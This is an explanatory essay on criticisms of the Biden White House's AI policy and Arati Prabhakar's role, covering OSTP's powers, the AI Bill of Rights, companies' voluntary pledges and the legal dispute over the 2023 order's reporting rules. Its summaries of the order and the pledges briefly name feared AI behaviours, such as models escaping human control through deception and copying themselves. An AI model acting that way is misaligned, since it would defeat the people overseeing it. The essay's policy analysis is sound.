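# Criticisms of Arati Prabhakar's and the Biden White House's approach to AI

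## What did the Biden White House do about AI, and what was Prabhakar's part?

Arati Prabhakar is an American engineer and applied physicist who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and served as President Joe Biden's science adviser from October 2022 to January 2025. In those years, chatbots such as ChatGPT made artificial intelligence an issue for the White House. The Biden administration published principles for automated systems, collected safety pledges from AI companies, issued a long executive order and wrote rules for federal agencies' use of AI. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

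Some critics thought this policy did too much, and others thought it did too little. Most criticized the White House as a whole and did not mention Prabhakar. She was one of several senior officials who worked on AI, and her office had less power than its place in the White House suggests, so it matters who made each decision that critics complained about.

### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the White House's science advisory staff. Under federal law, the director's main duty is to advise the president on the scientific and technical side of questions that reach the top of government. The director also assesses federal work in science and technology, helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review research spending, and helps the president coordinate research programmes across departments. The president can assign other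 tasks. None of the listed duties lets OSTP write rules for companies, inspect them or fine them.

OSTP is also small. Congress gave it $7.96 million for 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), and the president's budget asked for the equivalent of 46 full-time staff. An OSTP list from October 2022 had 136 names, but many of the office's people are on loan from other agencies and universities or are fellows, often paid by outside bodies. The office mostly produces white papers, strategies and frameworks that other parts of government may or may not adopt. TechTarget's *AI Bill of Rights blueprint lacks enforceability* pointed out that OSTP cannot make businesses follow its recommendations.

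The director does have access to the president. Biden also made Prabhakar Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a post that allows for confidential advice, and he was the first president to include the science adviser in the Cabinet. She could use that access to ask others to act. In Hendrix's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (2024), she described how her office responded to the spread of AI-generated nude images of women and girls. Together with the White House Gender Policy Council, it called on companies to help, for example by asking payment processors to enforce their existing terms of use. She said the White House would meanwhile keep pressing Congress for legislation.

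### Prabhakar before and at the White House

Prabhakar had worked in both government and the technology industry before she took the job. From 1993 she led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that later wrote the government's guidance on AI risk. She then spent about 15 years in Silicon Valley as a technology executive and venture capitalist, as Harvey recounts in *Her job* (2024). In 2012 she returned to Washington to run the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

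Prabhakar's best-known contribution to Biden's AI policy was showing him ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. By her account in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), they asked the chatbot about a fairly obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case to a first grader, write a legal brief and write a song. Biden immediately asked how people would use it, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. The profile adds that the executive order might not have happened without her. That is hard to verify, because the account of the meeting is her own and chatbots already had the attention of most of Washington. The timing does fit her statement to Hendrix that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris turned their focus to AI that spring.

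### The measures in date order

| Date | Measure | Who issued it | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2022 | AI Bill of Rights | OSTP | Nobody |
| January 2023 | NIST framework | NIST | Nobody; organisations could choose to follow it |
| July and September 2023 | Voluntary commitments | 15 AI companies, at the White House's request | The companies, by their own promise |
| 30 October 2023 | The 2023 executive order | Biden | Federal agencies and, through the Commerce Department, developers of the largest AI models |
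| March 2024 | OMB guidance | OMB | Federal agencies that use AI, except in national security systems |
| 20 January 2025 | Repeal of the 2023 executive order | Trump | Federal agencies, which lost the order's instructions |

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the AI Bill of Rights) is a 73-page paper that sets out five principles. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), introduced them as protections that everyone in America should have. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have a say in how their data is used, know when a system is making decisions about them and why it reached its result, and be able to turn to a human where appropriate. Most of the paper consists of practical steps and examples. Its legal notice, in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About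 this document*, says the paper is "non-binding" and is not a statement of US government policy. A later campaign sought to make it binding.

Prabhakar had almost nothing to do with writing the AI Bill of Rights, which came out the day after she took office on 3 October 2022. Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who was acting head of OSTP before her, had set out the plan in an article in October 2021, and Nelson, Sorelle Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer led the year of work that followed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped draft the paper, described the process in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). His team held public meetings and listening sessions, asked for written evidence on biometric technology, and met companies and a group of high-school activists. They then went through the text with agencies across the government until the agencies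 were comfortable with it. He left OSTP in August 2022, before Prabhakar arrived. When the White House released the paper, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, was still gathering signatures for *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022), an open letter urging her to carry the project forward. Objections to what the AI Bill of Rights contains or leaves out are therefore objections to the work of Nelson's team and the agencies that cleared it, but Prabhakar was in charge of OSTP for what the White House did with it afterwards.

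In January 2023, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations on identifying and reducing the risks of their AI systems. Prabhakar had left NIST about 25 years earlier, and the credit or blame for the framework belongs to the agency.

Biden and Harris then called in the heads of leading AI firms in the spring of 2023, and Harris told them they had "an ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make sure their products were safe and secure. In July, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to pledges on safety, security and trust. Eight more had joined by mid-September. Prabhakar told a House subcommittee, in *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023), that these commitments would serve as "a bridge to regulation". She had been franker about their limits a month earlier, in an Associated Press interview that Fortune ran as *White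 House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be ...* (2023). She said that the market constrains how far a company can go, however good its intentions, and that the pledges were "only one part of it".

Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and consists almost entirely of instructions to departments, most with a deadline. For example, NIST was to write guidance on testing, the Energy Department was to build tools for evaluating whether models could help with weapons, and the State Department was to ease visas for AI experts. Executive orders direct the executive branch, so this one had only a narrow reach into private business. The main exception was a requirement that the Commerce Department make developers of models above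 a certain compute threshold report on their training, security and safety tests. The order cited the Defense Production Act as the authority for this. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules for American cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models. The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulatory agencies, and in several places it only encouraged them to act.

The OMB guidance was the part of the programme with the most direct force inside government. OMB issued a draft soon after the executive order and the final version, Memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024. Harvey reported that agencies had to adopt risk-management practices for AI, publish information about their use of it and appoint chief AI officers. Prabhakar gave an example from the draft in a speech that appears in Cuéllar and Prabhakar's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023). An agency that wants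 AI to help decide who gets social benefits would first have to deal with algorithmic discrimination and give people a way to appeal. The AI Bill of Rights had recommended something similar, and the guidance made it an obligation, though only for the government. Friedler, who co-wrote the AI Bill of Rights, also contributed to the OMB guidance, according to the note on contributors in Friedler and Selbst's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025).

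Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as a note in the U.S. Code confirms. Prabhakar left office the same day. In a follow-up order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told three of his advisers to review at once every policy and rule that agencies had adopted under Biden's order. One was the new Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, who held Prabhakar's former post. The AI Bill of Rights, the NIST framework and the companies' pledges predated Biden's order and did not depend on it, so the repeal did not cancel them.

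### Who was responsible for what

The 2023 executive order is the best guide to who did what, because it assigns each task to an office. It assigned the reporting requirement to Commerce, and a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI to the national security adviser and the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy, Bruce Reed. Reed also chaired the new White House AI Council, which was set up to coordinate the whole effort. The order lists 28 officials as the council's other members, with the director of OSTP twentieth. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, also worked on the policy.

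Prabhakar's own assignments were more modest. She had 180 days to produce a framework encouraging sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders, so that nobody could use AI-designed sequences to build a biological weapon. To give the framework force, OSTP relied on agencies that fund life-science research, which were to make their grantees buy only from sellers that followed it. She and the head of OMB also had 45 days to work out where the government most needed AI specialists and how to hire them faster. She told Hendrix that she was "particularly passionate" about that assignment.

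It is less clear how much she shaped the rest of the order. Harvey writes that OSTP "helped craft" it, and Prabhakar said she was "very proud of" the work, but neither attributes any particular clause to her. She seems to have been an influential adviser and one of the policy's main public defenders. She did not run the reporting requirement and could not enforce the companies' pledges, so criticism of either applies first to Biden, and to Commerce or the companies respectively, before it applies to her.

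### Her position

Prabhakar's most frequent message was that the country must manage AI's risks so that it can seize the benefits. In her testimony she sorted the risks into four groups: fraud and false information, safety and security, privacy and civil rights, and jobs and the economy. She said that existing law could deal with several of them, but that Congress would have to pass more laws.

Prabhakar declined to rank sudden disasters above slow ones. In the speech with Cuéllar, she said that an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological attack could do its damage in weeks, the erosion of trust in what is true might take years, and harm from biased decisions on jobs and mortgages could play out over whole lifetimes. She thought all of these could be catastrophic. She also warned that capable models were getting cheap. MosaicML had spent $450,000 to train a model that performed about as well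 as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost more than $4 million. Policy, she said, had to allow for a fast-spreading technology.

Her favourite comparison was with medicine. In a 2023 interview carried by Fortune, the Associated Press asked her whether it was realistic to demand that AI models be explainable. She answered that the systems are black boxes by nature, but that she takes a medicine every day without being able to predict exactly how it will act on her cells. Before clinical trials, she said, a seller could offer you a powder that might cure you or kill you. Trials gave people enough knowledge to use drugs well, and she said AI needed something similar.

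She gave the fullest version to Hendrix a year later. Clinical trials are imperfect, she said, but they show when a drug is safe and effective enough for patients with a given disease. An AI model likewise has to be safe, effective and trustworthy enough for its specific use, and a language model that gives medical advice has to meet a different test from one that suggests ideas for poems. The science of such testing, she said, was still at an early stage. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave dangerously or break its rules, was a start, but much deeper research was needed.

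Prabhakar's comparison with drugs is a good account of what we should want to know about an AI system. By that standard, we would need evidence about a particular use, but not perfection or a full explanation of how the system works. The comparison is less helpful on who should decide. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell its product, and none of the Biden measures gave any agency that power over AI models in general. Prabhakar was talking about methods of measurement and did not propose a licensing system, but a listener could easily take the comparison as an argument for one, or as a reminder that the policy lacked one.

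Industry and free-market critics said the White House had overreached, above all by making AI developers report to the government. Safety advocates said it relied too heavily on promises the companies could break. Civil-rights and privacy groups said it did too little about harms AI was already causing. This concern was behind the Electronic Privacy Information Center's July 2023 appeal, listed in its *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, for a national strategy centred on risks and rights instead of "aggressive adoption".

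## Was it lawful and wise to make AI developers report to the government?

Free-market critics attacked section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order harder than any other part, because it applied to private companies and not only to federal agencies. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters. The critics said that Biden had no legal power to require these reports and that the reports would do more harm than good.

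### What companies had to report

The text in the Federal Register (2023) required reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to. The term means a broadly capable model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had built in safeguards against such uses.

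These developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and how the weights were protected. They also had to report their red-teaming results and what they had done about any dangers they found. Until NIST had written its guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners had to report only the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster.

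Biden left Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and set temporary ones in the meantime. The general threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could together, in theory, perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

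A common rule of thumb shows how large a model this meant. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with one trillion parameters and about 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore just reaches the general threshold:

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (16.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁶

A cluster of the reportable size would take about eleven and a half days to do that much arithmetic at its full theoretical speed, and real training runs are slower.

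Section 4.2 did not require companies to get a licence or hand over their model weights, and it gave Commerce no power to delay a training run or block a release.

### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

Biden cited the Defense Production Act as his authority. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get defence supplies. Presidents have mostly used it to have urgent orders filled first or to pay for new factories and mines. Trump used it during the pandemic to get ventilators made, and Biden later used it to speed up the supply of baby formula.

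Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, thought that AI reports did not belong on that list. In March 2024 she chaired a hearing on the order, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). "What does this have to do with defense production?" she asked. She said that the country was not at war and that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had no natural end. Twenty state attorneys general had also objected to the order in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo the month before. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, a witness at the hearing, quoted their complaint that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything".

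The most detailed version came from Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who now works for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that the Act deals with one danger, that American industry will be unable to supply what the country needs for defence or disaster recovery. He saw no such shortage of AI, since the United States led the world in it and the order itself described capabilities as advancing at "rapid speed". The reporting requirement, he wrote, would not produce any more AI, only "reams of filings to the Federal Government" and a precedent for presidents who want to regulate the economy on their own. He also thought that Biden had acted ahead of Congress, where a tracker he cited listed 78 active bills on AI.

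The argument about emergencies is weaker than it sounds, because a president does not have to wait for a war to use the Defense Production Act. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, quotes the Act as covering defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Elsewhere in section 4.2, Biden did rely on a declared emergency, over malicious cyber activity, when he told Commerce to draft rules on the foreign customers of American cloud providers. But he used a different law for those rules, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the dispute over the Defense Production Act does not affect them.

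The best defence of the reporting requirement is that the Act also lets the government collect information from industry without ordering anyone to make anything. Biden's order did not name the provision it relied on, but Chilson thought section 705 was the most likely. As Mehra quotes it, that section lets the president demand reports and inspect records to enforce the Act, and also gather information for studies of how well American industry can support national defence. At the hearing, Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the government had ever used the Act only to collect information. Thierer and Chilson could not think of an earlier case. Their answer is hard to reconcile with Chilson's written testimony, in which he said that section 705 is most commonly used for "industrial base assessments".

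Mehra accepts that the language is broad but argues that it must serve the Act's purpose of ensuring that critical goods and services are available for national defence. Biden justified his order partly by fraud, bias and lost jobs, which are far from that purpose. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the aims of the law behind it. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court told judges to hesitate before concluding that Congress had handed over a power of great economic or political significance. Courts have traditionally applied that doctrine to agency regulations, as Mehra acknowledges, and nobody had good figures for what the reporting would cost.

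This argument works better against the order as a whole than against section 4.2. The worries about bias and jobs come from other parts of the order, while most of section 4.2 is about biological weapons, hacking, self-copying models and the security of model weights. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, "whether physical or cyber-based". A survey of who is training the largest models, and where the largest clusters are, seems fairly close to a study of industrial capability. The critics' case is strongest against the permanent duty to report safety tests and the measures taken in response, which is harder to justify as such a study because officials would learn how risky a product is but very little about whether industry can supply it.

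Mehra also concedes more than the other critics, suggesting in the brief that courts would probably defer to a president who ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. If that is right, the government can force AI companies to make some disclosures, and the dispute is about which ones and for what stated reason.

The order's defenders at the hearing hardly used the survey argument. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued instead that Congress had failed to legislate on AI. He said Congress had passed 31 laws since January 2023, half of them to name post offices, and none of the AI bills. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, agreed that Biden had turned to the Act because Congress had not acted. That explains why Biden wanted to use the Act, but a president does not gain legal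 powers because Congress is slow. William Timmons, a Republican who agreed that Congress needed to deal with AI, made the same objection.

No court appears to have settled whether the reporting requirement was lawful. Mehra, writing in the order's last month, discussed how judges might rule but cited no decision on the question. Trump then repealed the order, which left companies no requirement to challenge.

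### Would the reports have done harm?

Witnesses at the hearing also objected to the reporting rule on practical grounds. Chilson expected some companies to keep their models just under the compute threshold to avoid reporting, "to the detriment of U.S. leadership in AI". He said others could move abroad, where governments were already courting AI firms with promises of lighter rules. Thierer pointed to Saudi Arabia, which had just announced an AI investment of about $40 billion, and to the United Arab Emirates, which had released an open model two and a half times the size of America's largest.

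Neither of them named a company that had shrunk a model or moved its work because of the order. The incentive to do so seems small. Prabhakar said in a speech that the leading models of March 2023 had cost an estimated tens of millions of dollars, or more than $100 million, to train. A firm ready to spend at least that much on a better model is unlikely to stay below the threshold just to avoid paperwork. Mehra adds that companies would have needed specialist staff to prepare the reports and might have released products later. This is plausible, but the brief doesn't estimate either cost.

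The attorneys general also feared the process would entrench large incumbents. The reporting requirement seems more likely to have the opposite effect, because its threshold exempted nearly everyone except the largest developers.

The worry that the government could not protect the companies' secrets was more substantial. Mace reminded the hearing that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before, and asked whether Commerce could keep the companies' data from China. Thierer said no, Turner Lee said yes, and Chilson said "No, and we should not have to." Mace also cited John Villasenor, a Brookings fellow, who had warned that the reports would give a target list to any country that wanted to spy on or attack American AI computing.

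Mace overstated the government's demands when she spoke of companies sharing their "crown jewel secrets" every day. The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", and the model weights would have stayed with the companies. But a file on where the largest clusters are and how each developer protects its weights would be very useful to a thief, and section 4.2 did not specify how Commerce should store it. The critics were right to want storage rules before the first report arrived.

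The critics were also concerned about how later presidents might use the power. In *White House Overreach on AI*, written testimony for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston (2024) warned that Congress rarely gets a power back once a president has claimed it. She wrote that people who liked Biden's policy should worry too, because the next person to hold the power might not share their views. At the hearing, Mace asked whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand sensitive plans from firms in any new field of technology. Thierer and Huddleston thought so, and Chilson said that the order offered "no limiting principle". Thierer feared that officials would use what they learned to pressure companies over what their models could say.

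Huddleston was less accurate about what Biden had done. She described a "permissioned approach" in which developers had to submit to government-run red-teaming. The order required developers to report results from tests based on NIST guidance, which is a real intrusion, but they didn't have to wait for approval. She argued more broadly that the United States had become the leader in internet technology by letting companies experiment first, and that the order signaled a different approach.

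Chilson had a related complaint about the rest of the order. Its definition of AI came from a 2020 law on research spending, where a loose definition did little harm, and he thought it broad enough to cover insurance models, search engines and financial software from the 1980s. The order required agencies to write guidance for everything the definition covered. Such guidance is formally voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission often cites best practices when it accuses a company of treating customers unfairly, and a court can adopt them as the standard of care in a lawsuit. That is a good reason to doubt that the guidance would always be voluntary in practice. The complaint has little bearing on section 4.2, because no insurance model or spreadsheet comes close to its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

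Turner Lee answered that clear expectations would help companies invest and that the order was preparation, not overreach. Connolly recalled that the Republicans' witnesses at an earlier hearing had called the order an important first step, though they also wanted Congress to take the next one.

### What Prabhakar said in reply

Prabhakar gave her best-known answer to the charge that rules would slow American companies down in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order. According to Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages*, she told a technology conference that regulation is "sort of like having brakes on a car" and that, if well designed, it "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control". She added that AI would reach its full power only when people trusted it. Connolly used almost the same comparison at the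 hearing, taking it from the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury.

The comparison is a fair reply to the view that every rule holds an industry back. But it predates section 4.2 and does not fit it very well. Under the reporting requirement, officials would have learned how fast the largest developers were going but would have had no way to slow them down.

When Prabhakar did discuss the requirement, she made modest claims for it. In the speech with Cuéllar, she said that monitoring very large uses of computing power would give the government "awareness when a new frontier AI model is being trained". In a June 2024 interview with The Verge, *Biden’s top tech adviser says AI is a ‘today problem’* (2024), she said that knowing which companies were using more computing power was helpful because big advances might bring new risks. But she named two other sources of new capabilities and risks that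 a count of operations does not measure: training on different kinds of data, such as biological or administrative records, and connecting models to systems that act in the world. She also said that the best current red-teaming methods were "not very good compared to the scale of the challenge". By her own account, then, the reports would have given officials an incomplete picture, based partly on weak tests.

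The interviewer also asked her about the argument that companies should be free of rules so they can beat China. She replied that this was not really what she was hearing, and that the industry, "astonishingly", spent a lot of time asking for regulation.

Prabhakar does not seem to have answered the legal objection in public. She did not mention the Defense Production Act in her prepared remarks with Cuéllar or in her 2024 interviews with Hendrix and The Verge. She came closest when she told The Verge that officials had given a lot of thought to "what worked under existing law", but she did not say how they had answered the legal question.

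### What became of the requirement

It is unclear how much Commerce learned from section 4.2. Chilson told the hearing he had heard that some companies were asked in mid-December 2023 to start filing information. This puzzled him, since people understood that no existing model had reached the threshold. The likely explanation, which he half suggested himself, is that the order also covered planned models. Six months later, Prabhakar told The Verge that she was not aware of any company having reached the threshold and that Commerce was still putting its guidelines in place.

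In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting rule that would have required AI developers and owners of computing clusters to report every quarter. The bureau wanted to add it to its existing regulations on industrial surveys, which suggests that the government's lawyers were relying on the survey power after all. Commerce had not made the rule final by January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden order that the rule was meant to carry out.

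Trump returned to the subject 17 months later, in his order of 2 June 2026. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by attacking the "bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years, then sets up a new way for the government to examine the most powerful models. Officials were to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

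The 30-day period was a compromise, since an earlier draft reportedly set it at up to 90 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described the final version as more favourable to industry because it gives the government a view of advanced models without a formal approval process.

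The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, noted that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. But Biden compelled companies to submit documents, while Trump invites them to let officials examine the model itself, which could reveal far more. Trump's order avoids the dispute over the Defense Production Act because it forces no developer to take part. It also selects models by their capabilities rather than the computing power used to build them, which addresses one of the limits Prabhakar had described, though only for hacking. And it provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, the kind of safeguards that critics in section 4.2 had said were missing.

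Even so, the new order alarmed some people who had welcomed the end of the old one. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, said on the day of the signing that it trusted Trump, but not his successors, to regulate lightly. Patrick Hedger, its policy director, said that earlier administrations had pressured technology companies over social media, and that without new safeguards or a law from Congress the framework "will not remain voluntary". This repeats Huddleston's objection, this time against a president whom NetChoice supports. Trump's ban on licensing offers only limited protection, since a later president can rewrite the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

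## Were the companies' voluntary commitments too weak?

On 21 July 2023, three months before the executive order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced eight pledges that the White House had persuaded them to make. Critics of the pledges agreed on little else. They included safety researchers, a linguist who thinks the fear of future AI is hype, and a conservative think tank.

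### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. In plain words, the companies promised the following:

| Subject | Promise | Only for new, more powerful models? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts red-team models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias | Yes |
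| Sharing information | Work towards telling each other and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards | No |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff | Yes |
| Outside reports | Reward outsiders who find flaws | Yes |
| Labelling | Develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made sound and images | Yes |
| Public reports | Publish what models can and cannot do, with the results of safety tests | Yes |
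| Research | Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | No |
| Public benefit | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments in September 2023, which brought the number of companies to 15. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

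Where a pledge mentioned particular models, it covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. So the companies promised nothing about testing the chatbots that people were already using. The wording also didn't make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date a new model came out. If it meant July 2023, the pledges would soon cover most leading models, but if it meant the release date, a company could release a model exactly as good as its rival's best without the pledges requiring any tests.

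The eight companies that joined in September signed a different version. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company has already made. This was an improvement, because a company some way behind OpenAI could have signed the July text and never built a model that it covered. The September version still did not cover smaller and cheaper models.

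The other weakness was enforcement. The text had no deadlines, auditor or penalties, and on the day of the announcement O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, noted that it did not say who would hold the companies accountable. The companies said only that they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House's own introduction called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and Biden said at the launch that the country would need new laws.

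### What the critics wanted

Safety-minded analysts mostly welcomed the pledges but asked for more. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations". His colleague Tim Fist thought it meaningful that the seven signers included most of the companies able to build the most advanced systems. But he wanted companies to be able to prove they had kept their promises, especially on security, where a measure can be in place but too weak to prevent theft. Both comments appear in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

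Scharre was harsher about one phrase in the White House's announcement, which said companies agreed that model weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". He called this "a gaping hole" because a company could simply intend to publish its weights. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online a day later. Once anyone can download and retrain a model, the developer's safeguards offer little protection.

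The Center for AI Safety, a research group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, strongly supported the pledges on the day they were announced. It then made what seems to me the most serious criticism of them in its *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, that the companies had promised to look for dangers but had not "commit[ted] to any particular response" to what they found.

 

The companies also had not ruled out releasing a model that crossed a "red line" of dangerous capability. A company could discover that its model helped people make a biological weapon, publish a report about it, release the model anyway and still keep all eight promises. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the pledges did not require companies to brief senior managers on test results before a release, or to let outside experts test the final version instead of an earlier one.

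The Future of Life Institute, which had called in March 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, wanted much stronger measures. Its director's statement for a Senate hearing, issued four days after the pledges, did not mention them. In that statement, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI*, Aguirre (2023) asked Congress for the power to halt development of models beyond GPT-4, a register of large computing resources, audits, and licences that a developer could get only by proving its system safe. The pledges included some of the testing he wanted, but they were not binding.

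Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to how the commitments were made and to some of what they covered. "We really shouldn't have the government compromising with companies," she said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*. She also attributed the attention to self-copying models and AI systems that use tools to "this AI hype train", a belief that language models are a step towards machines that might take over. Her first point is strong, but her second is weaker because the same pledge also included testing for bias, and the danger from tool use was already real. Caleb Withers of CNAS pointed to research in which a system built on GPT-4 had planned and carried out complex scientific experiments, some of which involved making chemical weapons.

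On the right, Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the pledges were "toothless" and that everything would "continue on essentially as normal". He thought Microsoft was "calling the shots". Cohen reported in *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech; Experts Are Unimpressed* that Microsoft's chief technology officer had hosted a fundraiser that Biden attended in June. The same article quoted Charles Sauer of the free-market Market Institute, who, contrary to Denton, saw the government "strong-arming these companies". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation was more patient and said the pledges would at best buy time to agree on which rules needed the force of law.

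Some critics would have accepted voluntary pledges if the companies had included ways to check them. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, asked for target dates, independent audits, agreed consequences for failure and a regular role for academics and advocacy groups, whom the pledges required companies to consult only "as appropriate". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog doubted that the pledges asked for anything new. Justin Kloczko wrote in the group's *The White House AI Guidelines* that many companies already tested their own models. Kloczko was wrong to say that the labelling pledge left out chatbots as such. It exempted sound and images that people could easily recognise as artificial, such as an assistant's default voice. The pledge also did not cover text, which was a more important gap.

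### Could anyone enforce a promise?

Brandie Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best case for the pledges. Nonnecke (2023) argued in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that the Federal Trade Commission could help hold the companies to account because it can act against deceptive and unfair practices. The promised tests and public reports would produce documents it could use. If a company falsely told the public that it had tested a model for a danger, the commission could treat that as deception.

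This is a good answer to the claim that the pledges had no legal effect, but it only applies to promises clear enough for a breach to be proved. An investigator could check whether a company had published its safety evaluations, but would find it much harder to prove that the company had failed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A deception case also requires a false or misleading statement, so it offers little help against a company that is honest about a dangerous model.

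Nonnecke's other legal argument was that compulsory rules might fail in court. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, because it compelled speech. A law that forced AI companies to open up their data and models might meet the same objection. That is a reason to be careful about forced publication, but it seems less of an obstacle to requiring confidential reports to a government department or requiring products to pass a test before sale.

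Nonnecke had sounded much less pleased a few days earlier. She told Tech Brew that "the elephant in the room" was America's reliance on voluntary measures while the European Union prepared a law, and that the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded". She thought the pledges were weaker than a law but might be the strongest step available in a divided Washington. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar were happier with voluntary commitments as a method. In ITIF's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023), they said that governments and companies could create and refine such commitments much faster than legislation.

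### How much Prabhakar conceded

Prabhakar agreed with the critics on the central point. When the Associated Press asked her in August 2023 which of the commitments had been hardest to get, she named none and said instead that markets limit what individual companies can do. Companies were "stepping up to their responsibilities", she said in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, "but we in government need to step up to ours", and she included both the executive branch and Congress.

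The interviewer also asked whether the planned executive order would include enforceable measures for AI developers. She replied that "many measures are under consideration" and that action would come fast.

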